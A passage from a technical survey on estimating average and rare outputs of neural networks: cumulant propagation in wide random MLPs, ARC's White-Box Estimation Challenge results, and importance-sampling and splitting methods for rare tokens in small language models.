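| Fourth cumulant of four different units | $n^{-3/2}$ |

One over the width thus has the same role here as $\beta$ had for magnets. Dropping cumulants above order $K$ should leave a mean squared error of about $n^{-K}$, but repeated units break this rule in two ways.

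The first problem is in the activation step. For two different units, each further term of the covariance series is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. If $i=j$, the covariance is the variance of $Z_i$, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For ReLU and a standard normal input, the series begins $0.250+0.080+0.007+\cdots$ and adds up to 0.341, so keeping only the first term makes the variance 27% too small at any width. Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of $\phi$ as well as $\phi$ itself. They call the resulting quantities power cumulants, and then convert them into ordinary ones with identities such as

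$$\kappa(X_i,X_i,X_j)=\kappa(X_i^2,X_j)-2\,\kappa(X_i)\,\kappa(X_i,X_j).$$

For $K=2$, this amounts to computing each variance exactly, assuming $Z_i$ is Gaussian.

The second problem is that when $K$ is odd, some cumulants of order $K+1$ in which every unit appears an even number of times are too large to drop. Random weights mix these cumulants so thoroughly that their sum alone provides most of the information needed for the next layer. The estimator therefore tracks this sum, called the full trace. For $K=1$, the full trace is the layer's total variance.

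### One ReLU layer by hand

Let a unit's input have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and write $\alpha=\mu/\sigma$. With $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal, the Gaussian averages for ReLU are

$$a=\mu\,\Phi(\alpha)+\sigma\,\varphi(\alpha),\qquad b=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\alpha)+\mu\sigma\,\varphi(\alpha),\qquad c=\Phi(\alpha).$$

They are the mean of the output, the mean of its square, and the first Hermite coefficient.

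For $K=1$, the estimator stores a mean for each unit and one average variance $s^2$ for the layer. The linear step replaces the mean vector $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and gives unit $i$ the variance $s^2\sum_jW_{ij}^2$. The ReLU step sets the mean of unit $i$ to $a_i$ and $s^2$ to the average of $b_i-a_i^2$.

For $K=2$, it stores the means $\mu$ and the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The linear step maps these to $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^{T}$. The ReLU step sets the means to $a_i$, the variances to $b_i-a_i^2$, and the covariance of two different units to $c_ic_j\Sigma_{ij}$, the first term of the series.

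Two ReLU units receive $x_1$ and $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normals. These two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, each unit has mean $\varphi(0)=0.399$ and variance $\frac12-\frac{1}{2\pi}=0.341$, both of which are exact apart from rounding. The $K=2$ estimate of the new covariance is $0.6\times\frac14=0.15$, while the true value is 0.180.

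Errors in the output start in the second hidden layer. Suppose a ReLU unit there takes as input the difference of the two activations, which has mean 0.

| Method | Variance of the difference | Mean output |
|---|---|---|
| $K=1$ | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| $K=2$ | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Exact | 0.322 | 0.178 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, even though it is exactly 0 whenever both of the first units are off, which happens 35% of the time. In a network with hundreds of units and random weights, no single coincidence of this kind matters as much.

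### The factorised version

The linear step is the most expensive part of the calculation. For $K=3$ the estimator has to multiply an array of $n^3$ third cumulants by the weight matrix, which takes about $n^4$ operations. But these cumulants have a simple structure. For three different units $i$, $j$ and $k$, the activation step gives, to leading order,

$$\kappa(X_i,X_j,X_k)\approx c_ic_jc_k\,\kappa(Z_i,Z_j,Z_k)+c_i\,d_j\,c_k\,\Sigma_{ij}\Sigma_{jk}+\cdots,$$

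where $d_j$ is the second Hermite coefficient of unit $j$, and the dots include the same product with $i$ or $k$ in the middle. The new terms are built from matrices, and the first term only rescales the array from the previous layer. The whole array can therefore be stored as three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $n$ rows and $J$ columns each, through

$$\kappa(X_i,X_j,X_k)=\sum_{m=1}^{J}A_{im}B_{jm}C_{km},$$

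averaged over the orders of $i$, $j$ and $k$. Multiplying by the weights now means multiplying three matrices, which takes about $n^2J$ operations.

Each layer adds $6n$ columns, so $J$ is proportional to the width and the number of operations per layer falls from order $n^4$ to order $n^3$. The final answer does not change, but the number of columns keeps growing with depth. Wu and colleagues count about $\frac73n^4L$ operations for the basic version and $30n^3L^2$ for the factorised one. Based on these leading terms alone, the factorised version takes fewer operations at width 256 for up to about 20 hidden layers.

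### Two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two results about the average squared error over random weights as the width grows, with the depth and activation functions fixed.

- The basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ for each output in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$.
- The factorised algorithm achieves the same error in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, provided $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$.

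Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, each taking about $n^2$ operations, so the basic algorithm matches sampling and the factorised one is faster by a factor of $n$. The basic algorithm matches sampling on these networks without running them, and Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is possible for all networks.

The algorithm takes the smallest $K$ with $n^{-K}\le\varepsilon^2$, so $n^{K-1}$ is below $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $K>1$. The basic version takes time of order $n^{K+1}$, which is then below $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the factorised version takes time of order $n^K$, which is below $n/\varepsilon^2$. The hard part of the proof is bounding the sizes of the cumulants, which Wu and colleagues do by induction on the layers.

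The theorems assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to it. The weights must be independent Gaussians, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ may not shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$, since otherwise $K$ would have to grow without limit. The hidden constants depend on the depth, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$.

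### Tests at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For reference values, Wu and colleagues ran each network on $2^{34}$ random inputs, about 17 billion. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with $N$ inputs has an error of exactly $1/N$. They compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers of width 256, the $K=1$ estimate takes about as many operations as two runs of the network, and the $K=2$ estimate takes about as many as 700 runs.

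With two hidden layers, the factorised versions had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same number of operations. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

At large widths the error fell in proportion to $n^{-K}$, as the theory predicts for polynomial activations. In narrow networks the algorithms did badly, and raising $K$ could make them worse. GELU and tanh activations gave results similar to those for ReLU.

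When Wu and colleagues also removed the two adjustments for repeated units, the power cumulants and the full trace, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. A direct application of the 2022 recipe would therefore have seemed to fail on the networks that suit it best.

The programs' advantage over sampling is generally smaller in running time than in operations, though they still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. They spend most of their running time on a small share of the operations, which the code handles inefficiently. The operation counts also assume routines, not yet in the code, that exploit the symmetry of the cumulant arrays.

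Depth is the method's main weakness on random networks, and the Alignment Research Center has opened a public contest to improve on it. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the second used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). One first-phase entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), ran each network on a fixed set of input points instead of using cumulants. The points were chosen so that every polynomial of degree up to 5 has the right average over them. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference.

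### The rare-event test

To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers and replaced the fourth activation with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is the probability of exceeding that threshold, which is often very small. They compared the factorised algorithm with $K=3$ against sampling with $N=5{,}695$ inputs, which takes a similar number of operations. They used 205 random networks and grouped the results by the size of the true probability.

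Sampling becomes worse than always answering 0 once the probability falls below $1/N$, here about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, the cumulant estimate had a typical error of under 30%. It beat every alternative until the probabilities fell to about $2\times10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times below $1/N$.

One alternative used the samples only to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then computed the probability from a Gaussian. Another also estimated the third cumulant from the samples. For probabilities below $1/N$, cumulant propagation was the most accurate, followed by the sampled third cumulant and then the Gaussian. So the third cumulant improves the estimate, and deriving it from the weights works better than sampling it.

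The final step also suggests why the method eventually fails. Measure the threshold's input in standard deviations from its mean, let $t$ be the threshold on this scale, and let $\kappa_3$ be the third cumulant of the rescaled input. Up to a similar term for the fourth cumulant, the estimate is

$$p\approx1-\Phi(t)+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,\varphi(t).$$

With $\kappa_3=0.1$, the correction raises the Gaussian estimate by 44% at $t=3$ and triples it at $t=5$. With $\kappa_3=-0.1$, the estimate at $t=5$ is negative. A slight departure from a Gaussian has a large effect far out in the tail, where the next terms of the expansion are no longer small. At sufficiently low probabilities, none of the methods did much better than an estimate of 0.

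### What changes in a trained network

Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the theorems no longer apply. More fundamentally, low-order cumulants may miss the important structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that the method starts with a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but that in a trained network particular higher-order departures can matter much more.

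An extreme example shows how inaccurate a Gaussian approximation can be. Suppose a layer has 31 units that compute all the products of one or more of five independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. Every unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of units is independent, so the covariance matrix is the same as for 31 unrelated units. The next unit adds them up and fires if the total exceeds 30. Under a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, the probability of this is about $4\times10^{-8}$. But the total is 31 when all five signs are $+1$, and $-1$ otherwise, so the unit fires with probability $1/32$. Random weights would almost never produce this arrangement, but nothing prevents training from producing it.

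Because the estimates are differentiable, Wu and colleagues could use them for a small amount of training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by gradient descent on the estimated loss, with $K=2$ and no sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest that this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, or because their errors are systematic, whereas the errors of random samples partly cancel over many steps.

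The Center hopes to handle trained networks by giving the estimator "advice" that picks out the higher-order cumulants worth tracking. The advice is updated after each training step, and it might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The Center doubts that this will work exactly as stated. For example, if the network first scrambles its own weights with a hard-to-invert function, the estimator may need a compact description of the scrambled result rather than the weights.

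Christiano and colleagues had already considered tracking only some cumulants to save time in 2022. Leaving out a covariance in such a selection led to the impossible average of $-1.2$. An estimator for trained networks would therefore need a better rule than setting the cumulants it does not track to zero.

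## Candidate easy and hard regimes in random networks

Cumulant propagation beats sampling on shallow random networks but loses its advantage as the depth increases. To compare this boundary with the one at $\lambda_c$, we need a network parameter that could be analogous to the fugacity. In the hard-core model, the fugacity sets the slope of the tree recursion at its fixed point, and estimation becomes hard once that slope exceeds 1 in absolute value. Random networks also follow a recursion, from one layer to the next, and the weight scale can set its slope.

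### The order–chaos transition

Suppose each layer computes $z'=W\phi(z)$, where the entries of $W$ are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance $s/n$. Take two inputs of equal length that differ slightly, and let $\delta_j$ be the resulting difference at unit $j$ of some layer. To first order, the difference at unit $i$ of the next layer is

$$\delta'_i=\sum_jW_{ij}\,\phi'(z_j)\,\delta_j.$$

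Squaring this and averaging over the weights removes the cross terms and leaves $\frac sn\sum_j\phi'(z_j)^2\delta_j^2$. In a wide network $\delta_j$ is nearly independent of $z_j$, so each layer multiplies the mean squared difference by

$$\chi=s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)^2\big],$$

which is the mean squared gradient of one layer. If $\chi<1$, nearby inputs converge with depth and the network is in its ordered phase. If $\chi>1$, they diverge and the network is chaotic. The transition is at $\chi=1$. Ben Poole, Subhaneil Lahiri and colleagues described it in 2016. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz, Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed that the depth to which information about the input survives grows without limit as $\chi$ approaches 1, and that much deeper networks fail to train.

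For tanh networks without biases, the transition is at $s=1$. Below this value, the activations shrink towards 0, where tanh has slope 1, so $\chi$ tends to $s$. Above it, they settle at a non-zero size and $\chi$ is greater than 1.

ReLU has slope 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, so $\chi=s/2$ and the critical value is $s=2$, the variance Wu and colleagues used in their theorems and experiments. But for ReLU networks without biases, the weight scale cannot separate easy cases from hard ones. Multiplying every weight by a positive number $a$ only multiplies the output of a network with $L$ hidden layers by $a^{L+1}$, and an estimator can divide this factor out.

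For inputs that are not close together, we can follow the cosine $c$ of the angle between them. If the inputs to a layer's units have variance 1, the Hermite series for the covariance gives the cosine after the next layer as

$$C(c)=\sum_{k\ge0}p_k\,c^k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\hat\phi_k^2}{k!\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]}.$$

The $p_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. If the weights keep the variance at 1 from layer to layer, the slope $C'(1)=\sum_kkp_k$ equals $\chi$.

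For ReLU, the cosine between two inputs that start at right angles rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.83 after 8, 0.93 after 16 and 0.975 after 32. The angle between them is approximately $3\pi/\ell$ after $\ell$ layers when $\ell$ is large. At $\lambda_c$, the influence of a distant boundary also decays as a power of the distance rather than exponentially.

### Estimation in each phase

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center argued informally in 2025 that an estimator should be able to match sampling in both phases.

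In the chaotic phase, the output varies over exponentially small distances, so its average combines exponentially many small, nearly independent regions. With $R$ regions, the average is typically about $1/\sqrt R$ times the output's standard deviation. Estimating the average as 0 therefore gives a squared error of about $1/R$ times the output's variance, and sampling needs about $R$ runs to do as well.

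In the ordered phase, the input to each late unit has a small variance $\tau^2$ over the network's inputs. Replacing a smooth activation function by its tangent line at the mean changes the unit's mean output by about $\phi''\tau^2/2$, a squared error of order $\tau^4$. Sampling with $N$ runs has a squared error of order $\tau^2/N$, so it needs about $1/\tau^2$ runs to match the tangent line. With $\chi=1/2$, this number of runs doubles at every layer. Late layers therefore add almost no error, and the problem reduces to the first few layers, which cumulant propagation handles well if the network is wide.

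Both arguments rely on something changing exponentially with depth, which does not happen at the critical point. Winer roughly calculates that the gradients of an MLP also vanish there, more slowly but just fast enough for the linear approximation to work. Nobody has proved this.

None of these arguments gives a multiplicative approximation. They compare the squared error with the output's variance, so an estimate of 0 can count as a success even when its relative error is large. The comparison with the hard-core model also fails because Winer expects estimation to succeed on both sides of $\chi=1$, and no theorem shows that it is hard on either.

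### When the outputs are nearly independent

The argument for the chaotic phase assumes that distant inputs give nearly independent outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson found in 2025 that, with a natural choice of weight scale, this is true of wide random networks exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean 0 under a standard normal input. Tanh satisfies both conditions, but ReLU and GELU do so only after a suitable constant is subtracted.

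A possible explanation is the constant term of $C$, $p_0$, which is the squared mean of the activation divided by its mean square. If the mean is 0 and the activation is nonlinear, then $C(0)=0$ and $C(c)<c$ for every $c$ between 0 and 1, so the cosine falls towards 0 with depth. These networks are always chaotic, because $\sum_kkp_k$ is greater than 1. If the mean is not 0, even unrelated inputs have a cosine of at least about $p_0$ after one layer, and $p_0$ is 0.32 for ReLU.

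Subtracting ReLU's mean of 0.399 and rescaling the weights to keep the variance at 1 gives $\chi\approx1.47$. The cosine similarity between two inputs then falls from 0.6 to about 0.07 after ten layers. With ordinary ReLU, it rises to about 0.91.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a test bed for the Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a network has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random one, the property has a short explanation that a computer can check. Nearly independent outputs make it easier to work out which properties would be a coincidence.

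At finite width $n$, however, different regions of the input space are slightly dependent because they share the same weights. The variance of a unit's input varies between units by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which for the shifted ReLU gives each unit a mean of the same order. The network's average output is then also of order $1/\sqrt n$ at any depth. Always estimating 0 is therefore only as accurate as averaging about $n$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor, rather than exponentially many. An estimator can correct for this by tracking means and variances, as the simplest form of cumulant propagation does. Tanh networks without biases don't need this correction, because their average output is exactly 0 by symmetry.

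### Depth, width and weight sharing

The weight scale drops out for ReLU, so the ratio of depth to width is a more natural parameter. For a fixed input, one random ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of the activations by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. After $L$ layers, the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about $5L/n$ across networks. This is 0.08 for four layers of 256 units and 0.63 for 32 layers of the same width. When $L/n$ is large, averages over random networks can therefore be a poor guide to a typical network.

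Wu and colleagues conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives an error of at most $c_K(L/n)^K$. Each extra order would reduce the factor $(L/n)^K$ 64-fold at $L/n=1/64$ but only 8-fold at $L/n=1/8$, while multiplying the amount of computation by about 256 at width 256. The constants $c_K$ may also grow with $K$. The bound does not change abruptly at any particular value of $L/n$.

For a narrow network of fixed width, the estimator needs an ever larger $K$ as the required error shrinks, but Winer points out that many of the series involved never converge. Their terms shrink at first and later grow. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in this limit, or when the depth grows without bound.

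Weight sharing may matter more than either. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step. If that matrix stretches some direction by 10%, and the activation function does not interfere, 100 steps stretch it almost 14,000-fold. In an MLP, the next layer has its own random weights and scrambles the direction. Useful structure is also much more likely to appear by chance in a recurrent network. If a computation requires about $b$ bits of the weights to take specific values, a random recurrent network contains it with probability about $2^{-b}$, however many steps it runs. An MLP that needs the same pattern in each of $L$ layers contains it with probability about $2^{-bL}$.

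The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than random MLPs. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so an estimator that worked on random ones might have to detect small programs that arose by chance. The Center thinks solving this case could be a major step towards the full matching sampling principle.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

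ARC's contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, tested how well existing ideas work in deeper networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Each entry in the White-Box Estimation Challenge is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network without biases and returns the mean activation of every unit over standard normal inputs. The weights have variance $2/n$, the critical value. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by 0.1 if the fraction is below 0.1. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its answer with zeros. The warm-up and Phase 1 settings come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

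| Round | Width | Layers | $L/n$ | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May 2026 | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | $6.8\times10^{10}$ |
| Phase 1, from June | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $2.7\times10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $2.2\times10^{12}$ |

The budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network in each round. Doubling the number of runs halves the error of plain sampling but doubles the fraction of the budget used, so the score stays the same above the 0.1 floor. An entrant needs a more efficient method to improve it.

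The Phase 1 results went against the Center's expectation. According to AIcrowd, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) describes moving from an analytic estimator that tracked the full covariance matrix to a sampler that scored 23 times better. Other entries combined sampling with analytic calculation. The one in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) samples through the first 31 layers, calculates the last one analytically and then applies further corrections.

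Many of the strongest documented entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set, as skye_nygaard did. Scaling an input only scales the output of these networks, so it is enough to average over directions. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published methods, jamesrahenry (2026) counted four teams that had built the same set of 66,048 directions. One of them, kaileh57, proved that the set's error, averaged over infinitely wide random networks, is within 0.023% of the lowest possible for any fixed set of that size with non-negative weights. A rule that adapts to the particular network could still do better.

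The same survey describes an experiment that limits how well one class of analytic methods could do. An estimator that the entrant trim_qewas supplied with the exact means and covariances at every layer would have scored about $5.5\times10^{-8}$, roughly fifth place. An analytic entry that Team Puffi submitted scored $1.65\times10^{-6}$, 2.6 times worse than the contest's sampling reference of $6.47\times10^{-7}$. The organisers removed two implausibly good scores from the top of the public leaderboard when they recomputed it in August. The new leader's score of $1.85\times10^{-8}$ was about 35 times better than the reference, but its method was unpublished.

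jamesrahenry, an entrant, measured the depth at which analytic estimation stops beating plain sampling. For each network shape, the experiment compared the two methods at equal numbers of operations, which meant $2n$ runs at width $n$. They broke even at about 24 layers for width 128, 32 layers for width 256, between 32 and 48 layers for width 512, and at least 48 layers for width 1,024. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at the break-even point.

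These figures fit the conjectured error bound. If the analytic error grows like $(L/n)^2$, the rate for $K=2$, then it matches the sampling error of $1/(2n)$ at a depth proportional to $\sqrt n$. Scaling from 24 layers at width 128, the predicted depths at the larger widths are 34, 48 and 68 layers. This boundary depends on the two algorithms and the budget, and it moves when either algorithm improves, whereas no polynomial-time algorithm can move $\lambda_c$ unless NP = RP.

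For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. The error of covariance propagation became more uniform across networks. On the worst network, it was 28.3 times the median error in Phase 1 and 1.4 times in Phase 2, according to *"Unusually easy leaderboard set" effect is gone* (2026). A change in this direction would be expected, since $5L/n$ fell from 0.63 to 0.08.

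Analytic methods did far better in this round. *Everything we tried* (2026), by the one-person team 504aldo, describes an estimator that tracks cumulants up to the third order, approximates the fourth, and uses no samples. Claude wrote all of its code. On 10 September the estimator was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard, with a score of $5.4\times10^{-9}$, about 200 times better than pure sampling. Correcting the analytic estimate with a small number of samples did not help, because that would have required reducing the sampling variance at least 33-fold, and the best available method reduced it only 1.5-fold.

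The leaders at that date had scores about half as large. They had not published their methods, so it was unclear whether they used any sampling. These standings also came before the final re-run on unseen networks, which decides the prizes. An entrant's forum post gave 15 November as the announcement date.

504aldo's experiments also show that early layers still affect the final estimate at the critical weight scale. Each ReLU layer adds a contribution to the third cumulants, and later layers carry it forward. Keeping only the four most recent contributions made the final error almost 50 times larger, and leaving out even one contribution made it about four times larger.

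## Estimating rare outputs of trained language models

No theorem like those for wide random networks covers trained language models, so most attempts to estimate their rare outputs use sampling methods that make these outputs turn up often. Statistical physicists have long done this by approaching a rare event through a chain of more common ones.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Choose a score $s$ that rises as an input gets closer to the event, and a series of levels $L_1<\dots<L_K$ such that the event is $s\ge L_K$. With $L_0=-\infty$,

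$$\Pr[s\ge L_K]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\left[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\right].$$

An event of probability $10^{-9}$ can be split into nine successive stages of probability $1/10$ each. Estimating one stage from $n$ samples gives a relative variance of $9/n$, so the product of the nine estimates has a relative variance of about $81/n$. With 8,100 samples per stage, or about 73,000 in total, the error is about 10%. Plain sampling needs about $10^{11}$ samples for the same error.

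Multilevel splitting writes the probability of a rare output as a product of larger conditional probabilities, one for each of a series of rising score levels, much as the product over vertices did for $1/Z$. In both cases, the hard part is sampling under each condition. Multilevel splitting does this by discarding the samples below the current level, copying the rest, and running a Markov chain that varies the copies without dropping below the level.

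A smoother version tilts the distribution instead of cutting it off. For a score $\varphi$ and a tilt $t\ge0$, let

$$p_t(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{t\varphi(x)}}{Z(t)},\qquad \frac{Z(t')}{Z(t)}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{(t'-t)\varphi}\right].$$

We can estimate $Z(t)$ by raising $t$ in small steps, estimating the ratio of $Z$ at successive steps, and multiplying the ratios, as when annealing the fugacity in the hard-core model. Each ratio is easy to estimate only if neighbouring distributions overlap. We can then reweight samples from $p_t$ to estimate probabilities under the original distribution.

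### Two peaks with nothing between them

Suppose a model writes texts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\varphi$ counts the capitalised tokens. In the model's ordinary mode, each token is capitalised with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With probability $10^{-9}$, the model instead writes the text in a rare mode, where that probability is 0.9. The chance of at least 90 capitalised tokens is about $5.8\times10^{-10}$, almost all of it from the rare mode.

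Tilting towards capitals multiplies the weight of ordinary texts by $(0.9+0.1e^t)^{100}$ and the weight of shouted texts by $(0.1+0.9e^t)^{100}$. The last column below gives how much probability mass each distribution shares with the one in the row above.

| Tilt $t$ | Share of shouted texts | Typical number of capitalised tokens | Overlap with previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-9}$ | 10 | |
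| 0.1 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 11 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 12 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 92 | 5% |
| 0.4 | over 99.99% | 93 | 88% |

Physicists call a jump like the one between 0.2 and 0.3 a first-order transition. Smaller steps restore the overlap in principle, since a step of 0.01 changes the ratio of the two modes' weights by a factor of only 2.2. But we still have to draw the samples, usually with a Markov chain that makes small changes. At $t=0.26$, where the two modes have equal weight, the probability of exactly 55 capitalised tokens is about $10^{-23}$. A chain that changes one token at a time has to pass through texts with exactly 55, so in practice it never moves from one mode to the other.

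If such a chain stays among ordinary texts, every stage overlaps well with the next, so the overlaps don't reveal the error. The final estimate for 90 capitalised tokens is then about $6\times10^{-78}$, which is too low by 68 orders of magnitude.

The hard-core threshold is less abrupt, because the crowded and sparse phases are identical at $\lambda_c$ and separate gradually above it. Annealing still works at the threshold, but at any fixed fugacity above $\lambda_c$, local Markov chains take exponential time on the worst graphs. For a language model, the nearest thing to an observed phase transition would be a curve that changes abruptly as some parameter varies, with the change becoming sharper as the texts get longer.

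### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. The models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and were trained on web text and Python code. For a given input, a model assigns each token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness is in the input.

The eight input distributions were each 21 to 34 tokens long, with independent tokens at each position. They included hexadecimal strings, English words, Spanish text, capitals after the words "He screamed", and a fill-in-the-blanks prompt. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and tried the other four only after finalising the methods.

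The reference values come from running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. The 256 target tokens were then picked at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At the lower end, a token came up only about four times, so its reference value has an error of around 50%. Each estimation method could use about $2^{16}=65{,}536$ runs, too few for most targets to come up even once under plain sampling.

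Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare output and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=\text{target}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=\text{target}]\right].$$

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance of such an estimate into two parts. If $q$ produces the event with probability $r$, then $N$ samples give

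$$\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly $q$ covers the different ways the event can happen. With $r=1/2$ and $\chi^2=1$, 300 samples give a 10% error however rare the event is. If $q$ neglects an important route to the event, $\chi^2$ can be enormous, and a small sample will not show it.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) samples each position independently. At each position, it raises the probability of tokens that, according to the model's gradients, increase the target's logit. It updates these probabilities after each of 256 batches. The method treats the effects of different positions as additive, so it can miss a target that requires, for example, two matching tokens.

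*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) avoids this limitation by sampling from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_{\text{target}}(x)/T},$$

where $M_{\text{target}}$ is the target's logit and $T$ is a temperature. This is a Gibbs distribution, and the method has to estimate its partition function. A Markov chain replaces one token at a time, using gradients to choose likely replacements. The method goes from $p$ to $q$ in one jump, with no intermediate tilts.

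The two activation-extrapolation methods use random inputs to fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits, then estimate the rare probability from its tail. *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) fits a Gaussian to the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits each activation into two parts and recombines them across samples as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Hilton recounts that the team developed QLD after finding that Gaussians fit the body of the logit distribution well but not its tails.

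The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions, after the fitted correction. Lower is better, and the constant represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

None of these estimates is precise. A method that overestimated every probability 11-fold would have a loss of 1.48, and a 36-fold overestimate would give 2.62. The loss also varied widely between inputs. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the fill-in-the-blanks prompt and 2.30 on strings of capitalised Python names.

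Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average at every model size. The extrapolation methods simplify the dependence between activations, much as mean-field estimates do with spins. They still beat plain sampling, although GLD barely did. From one layer to four, QLD's advantage over the constant fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while MHIS's grew from 0.94 to 1.15. Wu and Hilton suggest that ITGIS falls behind on larger models because those models are less like linear functions of their input.

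In the ideal case, where the two parts contribute equally to the rare output, QLD needs about $p^{-1/2}$ samples instead of $p^{-1}$. If one part alone determines the output, QLD gains nothing. An uneven split only increases the number of samples needed, so enough extra samples should make up for it. But when Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its performance levelled off below that of importance sampling, which they attribute to the independence assumption.

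### What the ranking means for the Center's agenda

David Matolcsi, who contributed theory to the project, called the outcome a negative result for the Alignment Research Center's agenda, because the method inspired by the Center's ideas did worse than the baseline. He added that first experiments are not conclusive, but that nobody should count the paper as evidence in the Center's favour.

In an October 2025 talk, Hilton agreed that methods that ignore a model's internal structure were performing better, but he still expected methods that use it to outperform them eventually. QLD uses only the last layer, and Hilton hopes for estimators that use the intermediate ones. Since a mechanistic estimator would have to find all the structure in a trained model, the Center went back to studying random networks.

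Another reason for the Center to continue is that developers can train a model to lower an estimate if the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training. An extrapolation method doesn't require finding bad inputs, so training against its estimate could reduce failures that no search can find.

The benchmark may also understate how well sampling can work. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but the team did not try them because it was more interested in extrapolation. The tasks were artificial too, since a simple filter could block any single unwanted token.

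### Splitting applied to activations and to text

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies multilevel splitting to the same benchmark. Its method, GA-AMLS, works on the activations just before the output. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the rare event is a score of at least 0. Between levels, a Markov chain perturbs the surviving activations, which is much easier than editing text because activations vary continuously.

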